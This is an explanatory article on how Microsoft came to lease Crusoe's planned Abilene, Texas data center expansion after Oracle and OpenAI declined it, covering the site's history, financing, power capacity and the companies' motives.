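# Microsoft's lease of Crusoe's Abilene data center expansion and its on-site power plant

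## The Abilene site, its companies and the units of power

In March 2026 Microsoft agreed to lease a data center development in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe had first planned for Oracle and OpenAI. A data center is a building full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Crusoe is building two for Microsoft, along with a power plant. Crusoe (2026) announced the campus on March 27 and expects the first building to have power in mid-2027.

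The first campus, next to Microsoft's, is larger. Crusoe developed its eight buildings for Oracle, the software and cloud-computing company, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The site was the first in Stargate, the $500 billion data center program that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. Microsoft's campus began as a plan to extend the first campus.

The industry measures the size of data centers by electric power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The property-data company CoStar uses the rule of thumb that 1 GW can power 750,000 to 1 million homes. The first campus in Abilene, a city of about 120,000 people, has a capacity of about 1.2 GW.

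### Who does what on the first campus

Lancium, an energy company based near Houston, provides the land and the connection to the power grid. Crusoe designs and develops the buildings. Oracle leases them, installs computers and runs them as part of its cloud service, and OpenAI uses the computing power. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a running record of the site by the research group Epoch AI, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Epoch AI compiles the record from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings.

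When it announced the first buildings in July 2024, Crusoe (2024) credited Lancium with land acquisition, the power connection and site engineering, and said that Crusoe itself would own and develop the data center. By October, Crusoe shared ownership through a joint venture with two investors, the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the data center investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. Crusoe stays on after construction to operate the buildings, while Oracle operates the computers inside them.

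### From Bitcoin to Stargate

Lancium originally planned the Abilene site for "Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive applications", according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021). Bitcoin miners run computers around the clock to earn new units of the cryptocurrency, so cheap electricity matters to them more than almost anything else, and the area around Abilene has a lot of wind power. The campus would cover about 800 acres and start at 200 MW, with room to grow past 1 GW. Lancium and its customers were to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 full-time jobs. Lancium's software would also let the campus use less power when the grid ran short, which a Bitcoin mine can do with little loss.

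The grid connection was the part of this plan that lasted. *Abilene Data Center Development*, an account by the builder, Mortenson, dates the start of work on a 200 MW substation to May 2022, two years before Crusoe broke ground. A substation lowers the voltage of power from high-voltage transmission lines so that a customer can use it. When developers of AI data centers came looking for sites, Lancium had one with a working connection and local approval for a very large load.

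Crusoe also moved from cryptocurrency mining to AI. According to its *Impact Report 2024*, the company started in 2018 by burning waste gas at oil wells to power mining, opened an AI cloud service in 2023, and announced the sale of its mining business in March 2025.

In June 2024 the city, the county and the development corporation amended their agreements with Lancium to allow a bigger project (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2024). Crusoe began construction the same month. The first phase was two buildings totaling a little over 200 MW. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas, data center campus*, Oracle originally planned to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier of computing at the time. The Stargate announcement of January 2025 changed that arrangement, after which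 Oracle dealt with OpenAI directly.

On March 18, Crusoe (2025) said it had started on six more buildings at Abilene, for a total of eight, with about 4 million square feet of floor space and 1.2 GW of power. It expected to finish in mid-2026.

A building can be energized, meaning connected to power and able to run, well before it is full of working computers. Crusoe says it energized the first two buildings within a year of breaking ground. Oracle's first racks of Nvidia chips arrived in June 2025, and on September 30 Crusoe (2025) declared the first phase "up and running". But Epoch AI judges that only Building 1 was fully operational by then, because satellite images still showed trucks and construction equipment around Building 2. It estimates that Building 2 became fully operational around December 24.

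By March 2026 two of the eight buildings were running. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above on March 24, though Epoch AI did not yet count them as operational. Building 5 was still under light construction, and Building 6 had no chillers, the machines that remove the computers' heat. The grid connection was further along. By March 10 Mortenson had fully energized a second substation, of 1 GW, using three temporary transformers until the permanent ones arrived. In a statement that month, quoted in Capacity's *Oracle and OpenAI abandon Texas AI data centre expansion*, Oracle said that two buildings were "completely operational" and the rest of the campus was on track. Crusoe, however, now expected to finish all eight buildings by the end of 2026, about half a year later than it had projected in March 2025.

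### How a data center lease divides costs and risks

Crusoe could not have paid for all this alone, so it formed the joint venture, which Crusoe (2024) put at $3.4 billion for the first two buildings. On May 21, 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase that covered the other six and raised the total to $15 billion. About two thirds of the money is borrowed. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for the first phase, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's law firm. It then led the lenders on a $7.1 billion loan for the second, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives slightly different totals of $9.6 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity, the owners' own money.

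They do so on the basis of a lease. The tenant signs it before the building exists, and the developer designs the building around the tenant's needs (an arrangement called "build-to-suit"). The developer and its partners then borrow and build. They bear most of the construction risk until the building is ready. If labor costs more than they planned, or a transformer comes late, interest on the loan accumulates while no rent comes in, and leases of this kind often let the tenant claim compensation for delay or even terminate.

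Once the tenant moves in, it takes on much of the owners' risk. It normally owes rent for the full term whether or not it still wants the space. At Abilene the term is 15 years, according to Sacra, while a generation of chips is out of date within a few years. Oracle holds the lease, so it would ordinarily still owe the rent if OpenAI's plans changed. The owners keep the risk of what the data center will be worth when the lease ends.

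The tenant also pays for the equipment inside the buildings. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the complete campus at $31.2 billion, roughly twice the size of the joint venture, and most of the difference is presumably Oracle's chips. The tenant pays for electricity as well. Husch Blackwell, Crusoe's local law firm, advised Crusoe on how to structure the sale of power to the data center's tenants.

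This is why developers want a signed lease before they borrow. An empty data center in West Texas is poor collateral because it earns nothing and another company might want a different layout or different cooling. A bank can lend against fifteen years of rent from a large company almost as if it were lending to that company. Crusoe's early announcements did not name Oracle, but they described the tenant as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale" company, meaning one of the biggest American corporations and an operator of very large data centers. That description mattered more to lenders than the name. A developer that loses a prospective tenant also loses the basis for its loan.

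Lenders had become more selective about data centers by late 2026. *With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026) attributes the change in the United States partly to local opposition and partly to doubts about data centers as a class of property. For Asia, *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (Asthana, 2026) lists the deciding factors as the availability of electricity, readiness to build and the quality of the tenant's commitment.

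Even a good tenant does not remove all of a lender's risk, though. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* describes how CleanSpark, a developer with a weaker credit rating, had to offer investors big concessions to finance a data center, even though the tenant was Meta, one of the richest companies in the world. Meta would start paying rent only if CleanSpark finished the data center. According to a Reuters report summarized in EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026), Blue Owl and other asset managers cite their long leases when investors worry, while the rating agency Moody's cites construction setbacks and loans that come due between 2027 and 2029. A lease is worth less to a lender if the building is late or if the owners have to refinance a construction loan in a bad market.

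### What the megawatts measure

Companies quote megawatts for several different things, often without saying which. The narrowest measure is critical IT load, the power available to the computers. Total site power is larger because it also includes cooling and the electricity lost as heat in transformers and cables. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is total site power divided by the power used by the computers. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every watt reached a computer. Crusoe aims for 1.2 to 1.3 and puts the industry average at 1.8.

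Each building on the first campus has 103 MW of critical IT load. It would draw about 124 MW in total at a PUE of 1.2, or about 134 MW at a PUE of 1.3. All eight buildings together have 824 MW of critical IT load, and the site would draw about 990 to 1,070 MW in total.

The widely quoted 1.2 GW differs from both figures because it matches the grid connection, which consists of Lancium's 200 MW and 1 GW substations. The connection is probably larger than the expected draw to leave a margin, since PUE is usually a yearly average and cooling takes more power on a hot Texas afternoon.

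Generating capacity is the most power a power plant can produce at any one moment. Because generators break down and need maintenance, a plant that has to run a site by itself needs more capacity than the site draws.

A power plant is "behind the meter" if it is on the customer's side of the meter that records what the customer takes from the public grid. Its power goes directly to the customer's buildings. A site can have both such a plant and a grid connection, as the first campus does. That campus is connected to the main Texas grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). ERCOT has to balance supply and demand across most of the state from second to second, so a gigawatt of new demand in one place is a serious matter.

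Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) says that the campus draws primarily on the ERCOT grid and that the on-site gas plant will "ultimately" serve as backup, in place of the usual diesel generators. Oracle has also described the plant as backup. But Crusoe's impact report says the plant, of about 350 MW, was also a way to power the campus sooner, and *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, suggests that the turbines may have been a main source of power until the larger grid connection was ready. That would fit a remark OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on a visit in 2025: "We're burning gas to run this data center" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

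The plant could serve in both roles. With all its turbines running, it could supply by itself the roughly 250 to 270 MW that the first two buildings need, but only about a third of the demand from all eight buildings at full load.

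## Why Oracle and OpenAI declined the expansion

Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI began discussing an expansion of the first campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW in mid-2025, but they never signed a lease for the extra space. When OpenAI (2025) announced five new Stargate sites on September 23, it described further building at Abilene only as "an additional potential expansion of 600 megawatts". Oracle (2025) used nearly the same words in a fact sheet.

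The figures do not quite match, since adding 600 MW to 1.2 GW gives 1.8 GW. If OpenAI was counting only the computers, cooling and electrical losses would raise the 600 MW to between 720 and 780 MW, and the site's total to nearly 2 GW. Neither company explained its figure.

The number of buildings is uncertain too. According to Digital Today, the Financial Times reported that the plan had at least two buildings for OpenAI, while The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reports that Oracle pressed OpenAI to take six. Six more buildings of the existing size would have had 618 MW of critical IT load, so the companies may at some point have considered repeating the first campus's design. Or The Decoder may have confused the expansion with the six unfinished buildings that Oracle had already leased for OpenAI.

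Crusoe began preparing the site before the negotiations ended. Land clearing for two buildings began around November 2, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, and building registrations followed in December. No tenant was yet obligated to pay rent, which was a risk for a developer that normally borrows against a signed lease.

### How the talks ended

On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the two companies had decided against the lease after long negotiations. Insurance Journal reprinted the article in full. Oracle's shares gave up the day's gains and closed 1.2% lower.

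On March 6, Bloomberg described a joint withdrawal by Oracle and OpenAI. Three days later, The Information reported that they had dropped out separately. It said OpenAI declined "several weeks ago", which probably means February. Oracle still planned to go ahead with the expansion for a different AI customer, unnamed in The Information's opening account, but gave up "last weekend". Because the article appeared on a Monday, "last weekend" could mean March 7–8 or the weekend before. The earlier weekend fits better, since Bloomberg's sources already described Oracle as out on March 6.

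If The Information is right, Oracle thought for some weeks that the site was worth leasing even without OpenAI, so OpenAI's reasons for declining were not necessarily Oracle's.

Almost everything known about the reasons comes from anonymous sources. The exception is a post on X by Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, on the day of Bloomberg's story. Katti wrote of the Abilene site that OpenAI had "considered expanding it further" but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". According to O'Brien, Katti added that OpenAI had more than half a dozen sites under development in the United States, including one in Wisconsin with Oracle. The post is good evidence that OpenAI turned the expansion down, but it gives little evidence of why, since Katti named no drawback of Abilene and no advantage of the other sites.

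### Financing and OpenAI's forecasts

Bloomberg's sources blamed the length of the talks on financing and on OpenAI's "often-changing demand forecasting". They did not say what the financing problem was or which company had it.

Oracle's finances are a likely reason for the decision. As the tenant, Oracle would have had to pay rent for years and fill the buildings with chips, and The Information put the likely cost of equipping and running the site at tens of billions of dollars. Oracle already had more than $100 billion of debt and negative free cash flow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, meaning that it was spending more on its operations and new equipment than it took in. Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, told Fortune (2026) that Oracle had three to four dollars of debt for every dollar of equity, depending on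 the definition, and called this "pretty significant leverage".

However, Oracle told investors on March 10 that it expected revenue of $67 billion for the fiscal year and $90 billion for the next. It also kept pursuing the expansion after OpenAI declined, which it probably would not have done if it simply could not pay. Financing could still have been the deciding factor, because a different customer would have meant different terms and perhaps different lenders, but no public account gives enough detail to tell.

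The complaint about forecasts is easier to understand. If OpenAI kept changing how much power it wanted and when, Oracle could not decide how much to lease or Crusoe how much to borrow.

A month later, Microsoft also rented capacity in Narvik, Norway, that OpenAI had considered. OpenAI had been in talks for space on the campus but did not reach an agreement with the developer, Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The two cases suggest, though only weakly, that OpenAI explored more sites than it meant to use.

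OpenAI's needs changed, but its overall need for computing does not seem to have shrunk. The Information said the decision did not mean that demand for AI computing was cooling. In late April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* found active development at all seven American Stargate sites, with more than 9 GW planned between them.

### Power and newer chips

The claim that power for the expansion was about a year away originated with The Information. Tom's Hardware credits The Information with reporting this and with calling the delay the "real reason" OpenAI walked away. The Decoder gives the same explanation but credits Bloomberg, whose story doesn't mention when power would arrive. Several outlets have repeated the claim, but they all seem to have gotten it from The Information.

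The claim is still plausible. At full load, the first campus should leave at most about 210 MW of its grid connection unused, far too little for a 600 MW expansion. Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) notes that the expansion would have needed either new substations and large transformers or a big on-site power plant with its own fuel supply. Neither is quick to build. Crusoe's later schedule also supports the claim, since Crusoe expects the first Microsoft building to have power in mid-2027, about fifteen months after OpenAI's refusal became public.

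Microsoft accepted that wait, but the delay presumably made Abilene less attractive to OpenAI than its alternatives. OpenAI has not published the dates it was comparing.

The argument about chips depends on the delay. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, releases a new generation roughly every year. Oracle was filling the first campus with Blackwell chips, and Nvidia planned to ship the next generation, Vera Rubin, in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's figures put Rubin's cost per token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) at about a tenth of Blackwell's. According to The Decoder, OpenAI decided to buy Rubin chips for a different data center rather than add Blackwell chips at Abilene. Bloomberg's story also omits this detail, which fits The Information's reporting better.

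A tenant can wait to choose its chips, so a building that gets power in 2027 can hold chips from 2027. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft will use Rubin chips at this site. Tom's Hardware's conclusion that OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware before the buildings opened therefore doesn't follow.

The argument works better if OpenAI wanted Rubin chips as soon as Nvidia could deliver them, in late 2026. OpenAI would then have needed buildings with power by that date, and the Abilene expansion would not have been ready. The chips would then be a reason a year's delay mattered so much to OpenAI, rather than a separate objection to Abilene.

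The decision also mattered in Texas because, as Argus Media points out, utilities have to plan lines and substations for data centers that may shrink, move or never open, and 600 MW is as much as a large power plant produces. ERCOT, the grid operator, forecast that demand would reach 200 GW by 2030, up from a peak of 87 GW in the summer of 2025. Joshua Rhodes, a research scientist at the University of Texas, expected only about a fifth of the headline projects to be built. He worried most about the cost: "if you cancel your expansion, who's left paying for that infrastructure?"

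### The winter outage

Bloomberg also reported that winter weather early in 2026 disabled some of the liquid cooling equipment at the first campus and left buildings offline for days. Liquid cooling carries heat away from the chips, and if it fails, the computers have to shut down. According to Bloomberg, such reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe.

Bloomberg did not present the outage as a reason the talks ended, and did not connect it with OpenAI's decision. Other outlets later made that link. Tom's Hardware, for example, names the weather alongside the failed financing talks in its first sentence. It also writes that "several" buildings went offline, although only two were in operation.

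If the outage influenced anyone, it was probably Oracle, which runs the computers in Crusoe's buildings and would have been leasing more of them. Oracle and Crusoe both told Bloomberg that their relationship was strong, though they would probably have said so anyway because they still had six buildings to finish together. But Oracle's interest in leasing the expansion for another customer suggests that it had not lost confidence in Crusoe.

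### What Oracle denied

Oracle said the first campus was on track in a March 9 post on X that dismissed recent coverage of Abilene as "false and incorrect". According to Capacity, which quotes the post, Oracle also wrote that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep" and that it had "completed leasing" for the additional 4.5 GW it had promised OpenAI.

None of this contradicts the Bloomberg story that Oracle was answering. Bloomberg had already reported that construction of the first campus was continuing and that the 4.5 GW agreement was on track. The only thing it reported that Oracle would want to deny was the end of the expansion, which Oracle did not mention. Ed Ludlow, one of the story's three reporters, replied on X that the companies "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease". He was repeating the original story, although Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate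 data center cancellation reports* (2026) calls his reply a correction.

Oracle posted again on March 10, the day it announced its quarterly results. It complained of "a fundamental misunderstanding of how AI data centers are built and operated" and added that "any claim that the planned capacity at this site is delayed is inaccurate". If "planned capacity" meant the eight buildings, Oracle was again denying something Bloomberg had not reported on March 6. The statement would be very odd if the phrase included the expansion, since Katti had already confirmed that OpenAI did not want the expansion.

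Even the narrower denial is open to question, because Crusoe's completion date for the eight buildings had slipped by about half a year. Oracle may, however, have been judging progress by the dates in its contract, which are not public.

Oracle had reasons to be sensitive about the word "delay". According to Ashraf's *Oracle Denies Data Center Delay Report After Shares Slide*, Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Oracle was pushing back some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, and Oracle denied any delays at any site. Shareholders had also sued Oracle over its disclosures about its data center plans, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this is why the company responded so forcefully.

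A screenshot of a LinkedIn post by a supposed insider, "Michael Su", spread on social media on March 9 and added to the confusion because it seemed to confirm the reports. The writer Ed Zitron pointed out that the profile's address did not match the name and that there was no trace of such a person having worked at any of the companies listed. Tom's Hardware treats the post as a fake.

### Where the 600 MW went

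Oracle and OpenAI's 4.5 GW agreement is separate from both the first Abilene campus and the expansion. The companies made it in July 2025 for sites across the country, and OpenAI valued it at more than $300 billion over five years. Argus Media confused it with the Abilene plan and placed the 4.5 GW at Abilene.

A source told Reuters on March 6 that the agreement remained on track despite the failed talks, and that one of the other campuses under construction would supply the 600 MW once meant for Abilene (Babu and Singh, 2026, *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan*). This agrees with Katti's statement, except that Katti wrote of "locations" in the plural.

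Whether Oracle needed to replace the 600 MW depends on how the companies counted capacity. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the Abilene expansion and three new Oracle sites, in Shackelford County, Texas, in New Mexico and in the Midwest, could deliver more than 5.5 GW. That would leave about 4.9 GW for the three new sites, more than the 4.5 GW Oracle had promised. But Oracle included the first campus in the 5.5 GW. By that count the new sites came to only about 3.7 GW, and Oracle would have needed the Abilene expansion, or something like it, to get near 4.5 GW.

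By March, Oracle appeared to have found the space elsewhere. The companies had since announced a campus near Detroit that was not on the September list, and just after giving up the Abilene expansion, Oracle said it had finished leasing for the 4.5 GW.

### Nvidia's deposit and the talks with Meta

Crusoe now needed another tenant. Bloomberg's sources said that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and began trying to persuade Meta to lease the expansion.

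Chip makers rarely put down money on a building that another company will rent. According to the same sources, Nvidia wanted to ensure that the expansion would hold its chips rather than those of its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). A tenant normally chooses which chips to install, so whoever took the site would decide which company got the order.

Meta might well have chosen AMD. In February 2026 it had agreed to install 6 GW of AMD equipment, ten times the planned size of the Abilene expansion, and it forecast capital expenditure of up to $135 billion for the year. The $150 million deposit was small compared with the sale Nvidia stood to win or lose. It was about 0.6% of the $25.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site will cost once Microsoft has equipped it.

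Neither Nvidia nor Meta has confirmed this account. Nvidia did not respond to Bloomberg, and Meta declined to comment. But Nvidia (2026) announced a similar arrangement in August 2026, in which it would provide credit support for land, power and buildings at a campus in Ohio that will house its chips, with OpenAI as the customer. It also invested $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy. The Ohio deal makes the report easier to believe, though it does not prove that Nvidia paid the Abilene deposit.

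Meta was still in talks when Bloomberg published. On March 11 The Information reported that Meta was still negotiating and that Microsoft was in advanced talks to lease hundreds of megawatts at the site. By March 24 Microsoft had an agreement with Crusoe, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Microsoft to rent Texas data center dropped by Oracle and OpenAI* (Babu, 2026). None of these reports explains why Meta did not take the space.

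It is also unclear what happened to Nvidia's $150 million deposit. Crusoe might have returned all or part of it when Microsoft signed, depending on terms that neither company has made public. Babu does not mention the deposit. If Epoch AI is right that Microsoft will install Rubin chips, Nvidia will get the order it was trying to protect.

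## What Microsoft agreed to, and why it wanted the site

Bloomberg reported on March 24, 2026, that Microsoft had agreed to rent the site, again citing unnamed sources. According to Babu's Reuters summary, the sources put the site at about 700 MW. A separate source told Reuters that OpenAI's existing agreements with Oracle had not changed. Microsoft said it had nothing to share, and Crusoe did not respond.

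Three days later Crusoe announced the project, named Microsoft and gave the power plant's size as 900 MW. The announcement does not use the word "lease" or mention Oracle or OpenAI, and it describes the campus only as "supporting large scale AI workloads for Microsoft". The claim that Microsoft is a tenant, rather than, for example, a customer of Crusoe's cloud service, therefore still comes from Bloomberg's sources. They are very probably right, since Crusoe confirmed much of the rest of their account and leases out its buildings on the first campus.

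Microsoft confirmed the lease in Crusoe's announcement, through a short statement by Noelle Walsh, its president of cloud operations and innovation. She said Microsoft was "focused on ensuring access to reliable and responsible infrastructure at scale". The only reason she gave was growing customer demand for AI.

Microsoft took over a site and a plan, with more than a year of construction ahead. In late March, Crusoe was still clearing land and preparing the ground. Some coverage made the site sound more finished than it was. The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*, for example, describes a data center "originally built for Oracle and OpenAI".

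### The terms that remain private

Neither company has disclosed the rent or the length of the lease. They have not said who will buy the chips, who will pay for the power plant and its fuel, or what Crusoe will owe Microsoft if it finishes late.

At the first campus, Oracle has a 15-year lease and buys the chips, and the tenants pay for electricity. Microsoft may have accepted similar terms, but it had a stronger bargaining position than Oracle did in 2024, because Crusoe had already started work on the site and had just lost the two companies it had planned for. Meta's interest would have helped Crusoe, though, by giving it someone else to negotiate with.

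Microsoft will probably buy the chips, since Crusoe's announcement covers only buildings, cooling and power. It is less certain which chips Microsoft will choose. On its July 29 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it would be among the first cloud providers to install both Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and AMD's competing Helios systems. Epoch AI expects Rubin chips at Abilene, but Microsoft has not ruled out using AMD's there. Nvidia reportedly paid a deposit to keep AMD's chips out of the site.

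The terms for power could matter almost as much as the rent. Microsoft bears the risk of higher gas prices if it pays for the gas, while Crusoe and its lenders bear that risk if Crusoe sells Microsoft electricity at a fixed price. Microsoft has since signed a separate 20-year power agreement with the oil company Chevron elsewhere in West Texas, according to *Chevron and Microsoft sign power deal for data centre in Texas, US* (Pattanaik, 2026).

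Microsoft's later filings have not filled these gaps. American companies must report signed leases that have not yet started, but they do so as one total in a footnote. For accounting purposes, a lease starts when the landlord makes the building available, so Abilene should stay in that total until at least 2027. At the end of March 2026, Microsoft had $196.6 billion of such leases, mostly for data centers, with terms of 1 to 21 years. That figure includes Abilene if Microsoft had formally signed with Crusoe by then; otherwise, Abilene should appear in the next one. Microsoft does not name its landlords, and BTW Media points out that the annual filing in July also left out locations and power.

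Microsoft reported $329.1 billion of future leases at the end of June, a total too large for a single lease to be identified from changes in it. The joint venture for the first campus cost $15 billion for 824 MW of critical IT load. At the same cost per megawatt, two buildings with about 670 MW would cost around $12 billion, plus the power plant. The rent over the whole lease would probably be higher, since the owners have to pay interest and make a profit, but it would probably still be less than a tenth of Microsoft's total.

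A change in Microsoft's accounting may make Abilene even harder to find in its accounts. In July 2026 the company began to assume that its data centers last 25 years, up from 15. Under American rules, a lease that covers most of a building's remaining life, often taken to mean at least 75%, usually counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in its capital expenditure. A 15-year lease would cover all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life. Unless it met another test for a finance lease, it would be an operating lease, which Microsoft excludes from capital expenditure. If the Abilene lease is like Oracle's, the buildings may never appear in that figure, although any chips Microsoft buys for them will.

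### Microsoft's return to leasing

Microsoft paused many data center projects in 2025, according to Drecksler's *Microsoft agrees to rent a 700-megawatt Texas data center* (2026). By the time of the Abilene deal, it had signed roughly $50 billion of lease commitments in a single quarter, so the deal was part of a return to leasing that had started months earlier.

The return was under way by October 2025. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that chief financial officer Amy Hood said on that month's earnings call, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." She said Microsoft would spend more on data center leases as well as chips. Chief executive Satya Nadella planned to expand AI capacity by 80% in the fiscal year to June 2026 and nearly double the company's data center footprint in two years.

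Microsoft had $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of June 2025, according to its filings. That total more than doubled by the end of March 2026, then grew by another two thirds in the next quarter.

| Date | Microsoft's leases not yet started |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | $92.7 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | $196.6 billion |
| June 30, 2026 | $329.1 billion |

Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high* reports that Microsoft added $132.5 billion of leases in the last of these quarters. That figure is the difference between the March and June totals, which exclude leases that have started, so it probably understates what Microsoft signed. The biggest increase came after the Abilene announcement, so Microsoft probably did not take the site merely because a bargain came up.

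Leasing lets a company expand quickly because many developers can build for it at once. Microsoft could hardly have found an undeveloped site in March 2026 and had a building of this size running by the middle of 2027. Abilene already had the land, the developer and a construction workforce.

West Texas was also one of the easier places to build. CoStar News' *Microsoft joins tech giant rivals betting on West Texas* cites an estimate by the property firm Colliers that power shortages, permitting and supply problems had delayed or canceled about $64 billion of American data center projects since 2023. Developers in West Texas could avoid some of these problems by burning local natural gas.

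Microsoft's withdrawal from another site supports the idea that how soon it could get power mattered a great deal. It pulled out of a data center that the developer Nscale planned in Essex, England, where delays to the power connection had pushed the expected supply date into the 2030s, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). The wait that may have deterred OpenAI from Abilene was much shorter, at roughly one year.

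### The shortage of computing capacity

The simplest explanation for the lease is that Microsoft had less computing capacity than its customers wanted. Hood had expected the shortage to ease during the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, but by October 2025 she had dropped that forecast. In July 2026 she told investors that demand still exceeded supply, and that when Microsoft brought capacity online early, customers bought it within the quarter.

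The growth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, makes this believable, because a company blaming a shortage for weak sales would not grow this fast. Azure's revenue was 43% higher in April to June 2026 than a year before. In the following quarter it grew 48% to $33.2 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*.

Still, Abilene could not ease the shortage of early 2026. Its first building will get power more than a year after Microsoft agreed to the deal, and installing the computers will take longer. A shortage explains the deal only if Microsoft expected it to last well into 2027 and beyond. Microsoft's other leases suggest that it did, since some do not start until fiscal 2033, according to The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln*.

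The site is also small relative to Microsoft's needs. Nadella said in July that the company had added about a gigawatt of capacity in the latest quarter, more than both Abilene buildings together will provide. Microsoft probably needed many sites, rather than this one in particular, and this one was available.

Nadella once sounded much less eager to sign long leases. According to The Decoder's story on the deal, he said in a podcast that he expected the building boom to produce a glut of computing capacity by 2027 or 2028, and that he looked forward to renting it cheaply. The Abilene buildings will open when he expected the glut. Either he changed his mind, or he decided that running short of capacity in the meantime would cost Microsoft more than overpaying on rent later.

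In July, an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would cope if the industry overbuilt. She said chips are the largest part of the cost and Microsoft orders them relatively late, so it can slow its purchases if demand falls. She also described spending on land and buildings as "actually quite flexible", especially when Microsoft builds for itself.

That reassurance is weaker for a leased building. Microsoft can postpone its own construction, but it can't postpone the rent on the Abilene buildings, which it could owe for 15 years or more once Crusoe delivers them. It could limit its losses by leaving them partly empty and not buying chips for the unused space, which would lose much less money than filling them with computers nobody wanted.

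Microsoft's customers have made much shorter commitments on average. At the end of June, Microsoft had $678 billion of contracted business still to deliver, with an average duration of 2.3 years. It can reasonably expect many of those customers to renew, but the later years of a long lease depend on sales it has not yet made.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's own models

Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and still owned roughly 27% of OpenAI in March 2026. O'Brien wrote that the two companies were increasingly developing AI separately, and the story's headline called Microsoft's move to Abilene "a telling sign of how far they've drifted apart".

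Microsoft was originally going to supply OpenAI from the first campus. It will now have its own buildings next door.

Microsoft has also become more serious about developing its own AI models. Nadella said in October 2025 that Microsoft had to pay for its own research and models because "in the long run that's what's going to differentiate us", as quoted in CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He also said that each time he turned down some business, he felt better the next day. By July 2026 Microsoft had announced more than a dozen new models in its MAI family, including its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Hood said computing for research was one of the main reasons operating expenses were rising.

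All of this gives Microsoft a use for more computers, but it does not show that Abilene is for MAI. Microsoft has not said what it will run there. Walsh spoke of customer demand, and Hood called the company's infrastructure "pretty fungible", meaning Microsoft can switch it between uses. Microsoft's own Maia 200 chips, for example, run both OpenAI and MAI models.

OpenAI could end up using the buildings it declined to lease. It remains one of Microsoft's biggest customers, and its business with Microsoft has been growing even though the two companies may be drifting apart as AI developers. In October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. A year later, dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paid Microsoft $10 billion in a single quarter, about 11% of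 Microsoft's revenue. As recently as March 2026, no customer had accounted for more than 10%.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude and a competitor of OpenAI, is another possible user. It disclosed in its October 2026 stock market prospectus that it must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, wrote that Microsoft had struggled to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models. More capacity would ease that problem whoever gets the Abilene buildings, so the capacity shortage explains the deal better than a break with OpenAI does.

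### How much the quick replacement shows about demand

Microsoft agreed to take the site less than a month after Oracle gave it up. On its face, this is good evidence of strong demand for data centers. Two of the world's largest companies had been competing for about 700 MW of unbuilt capacity.

The deal also added to the industry's total planned data center capacity, because OpenAI had moved its own planned capacity to other sites rather than cancelling it.

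Meta also stayed in the market, signing deals in June for about 1.6 GW at other Crusoe sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*). Sean (2026) calculates in *Leases Not Yet Commenced* that by November five companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, had about $1.3 trillion of leases that had not yet started. These commitments are much better evidence of demand than the speed of one deal.

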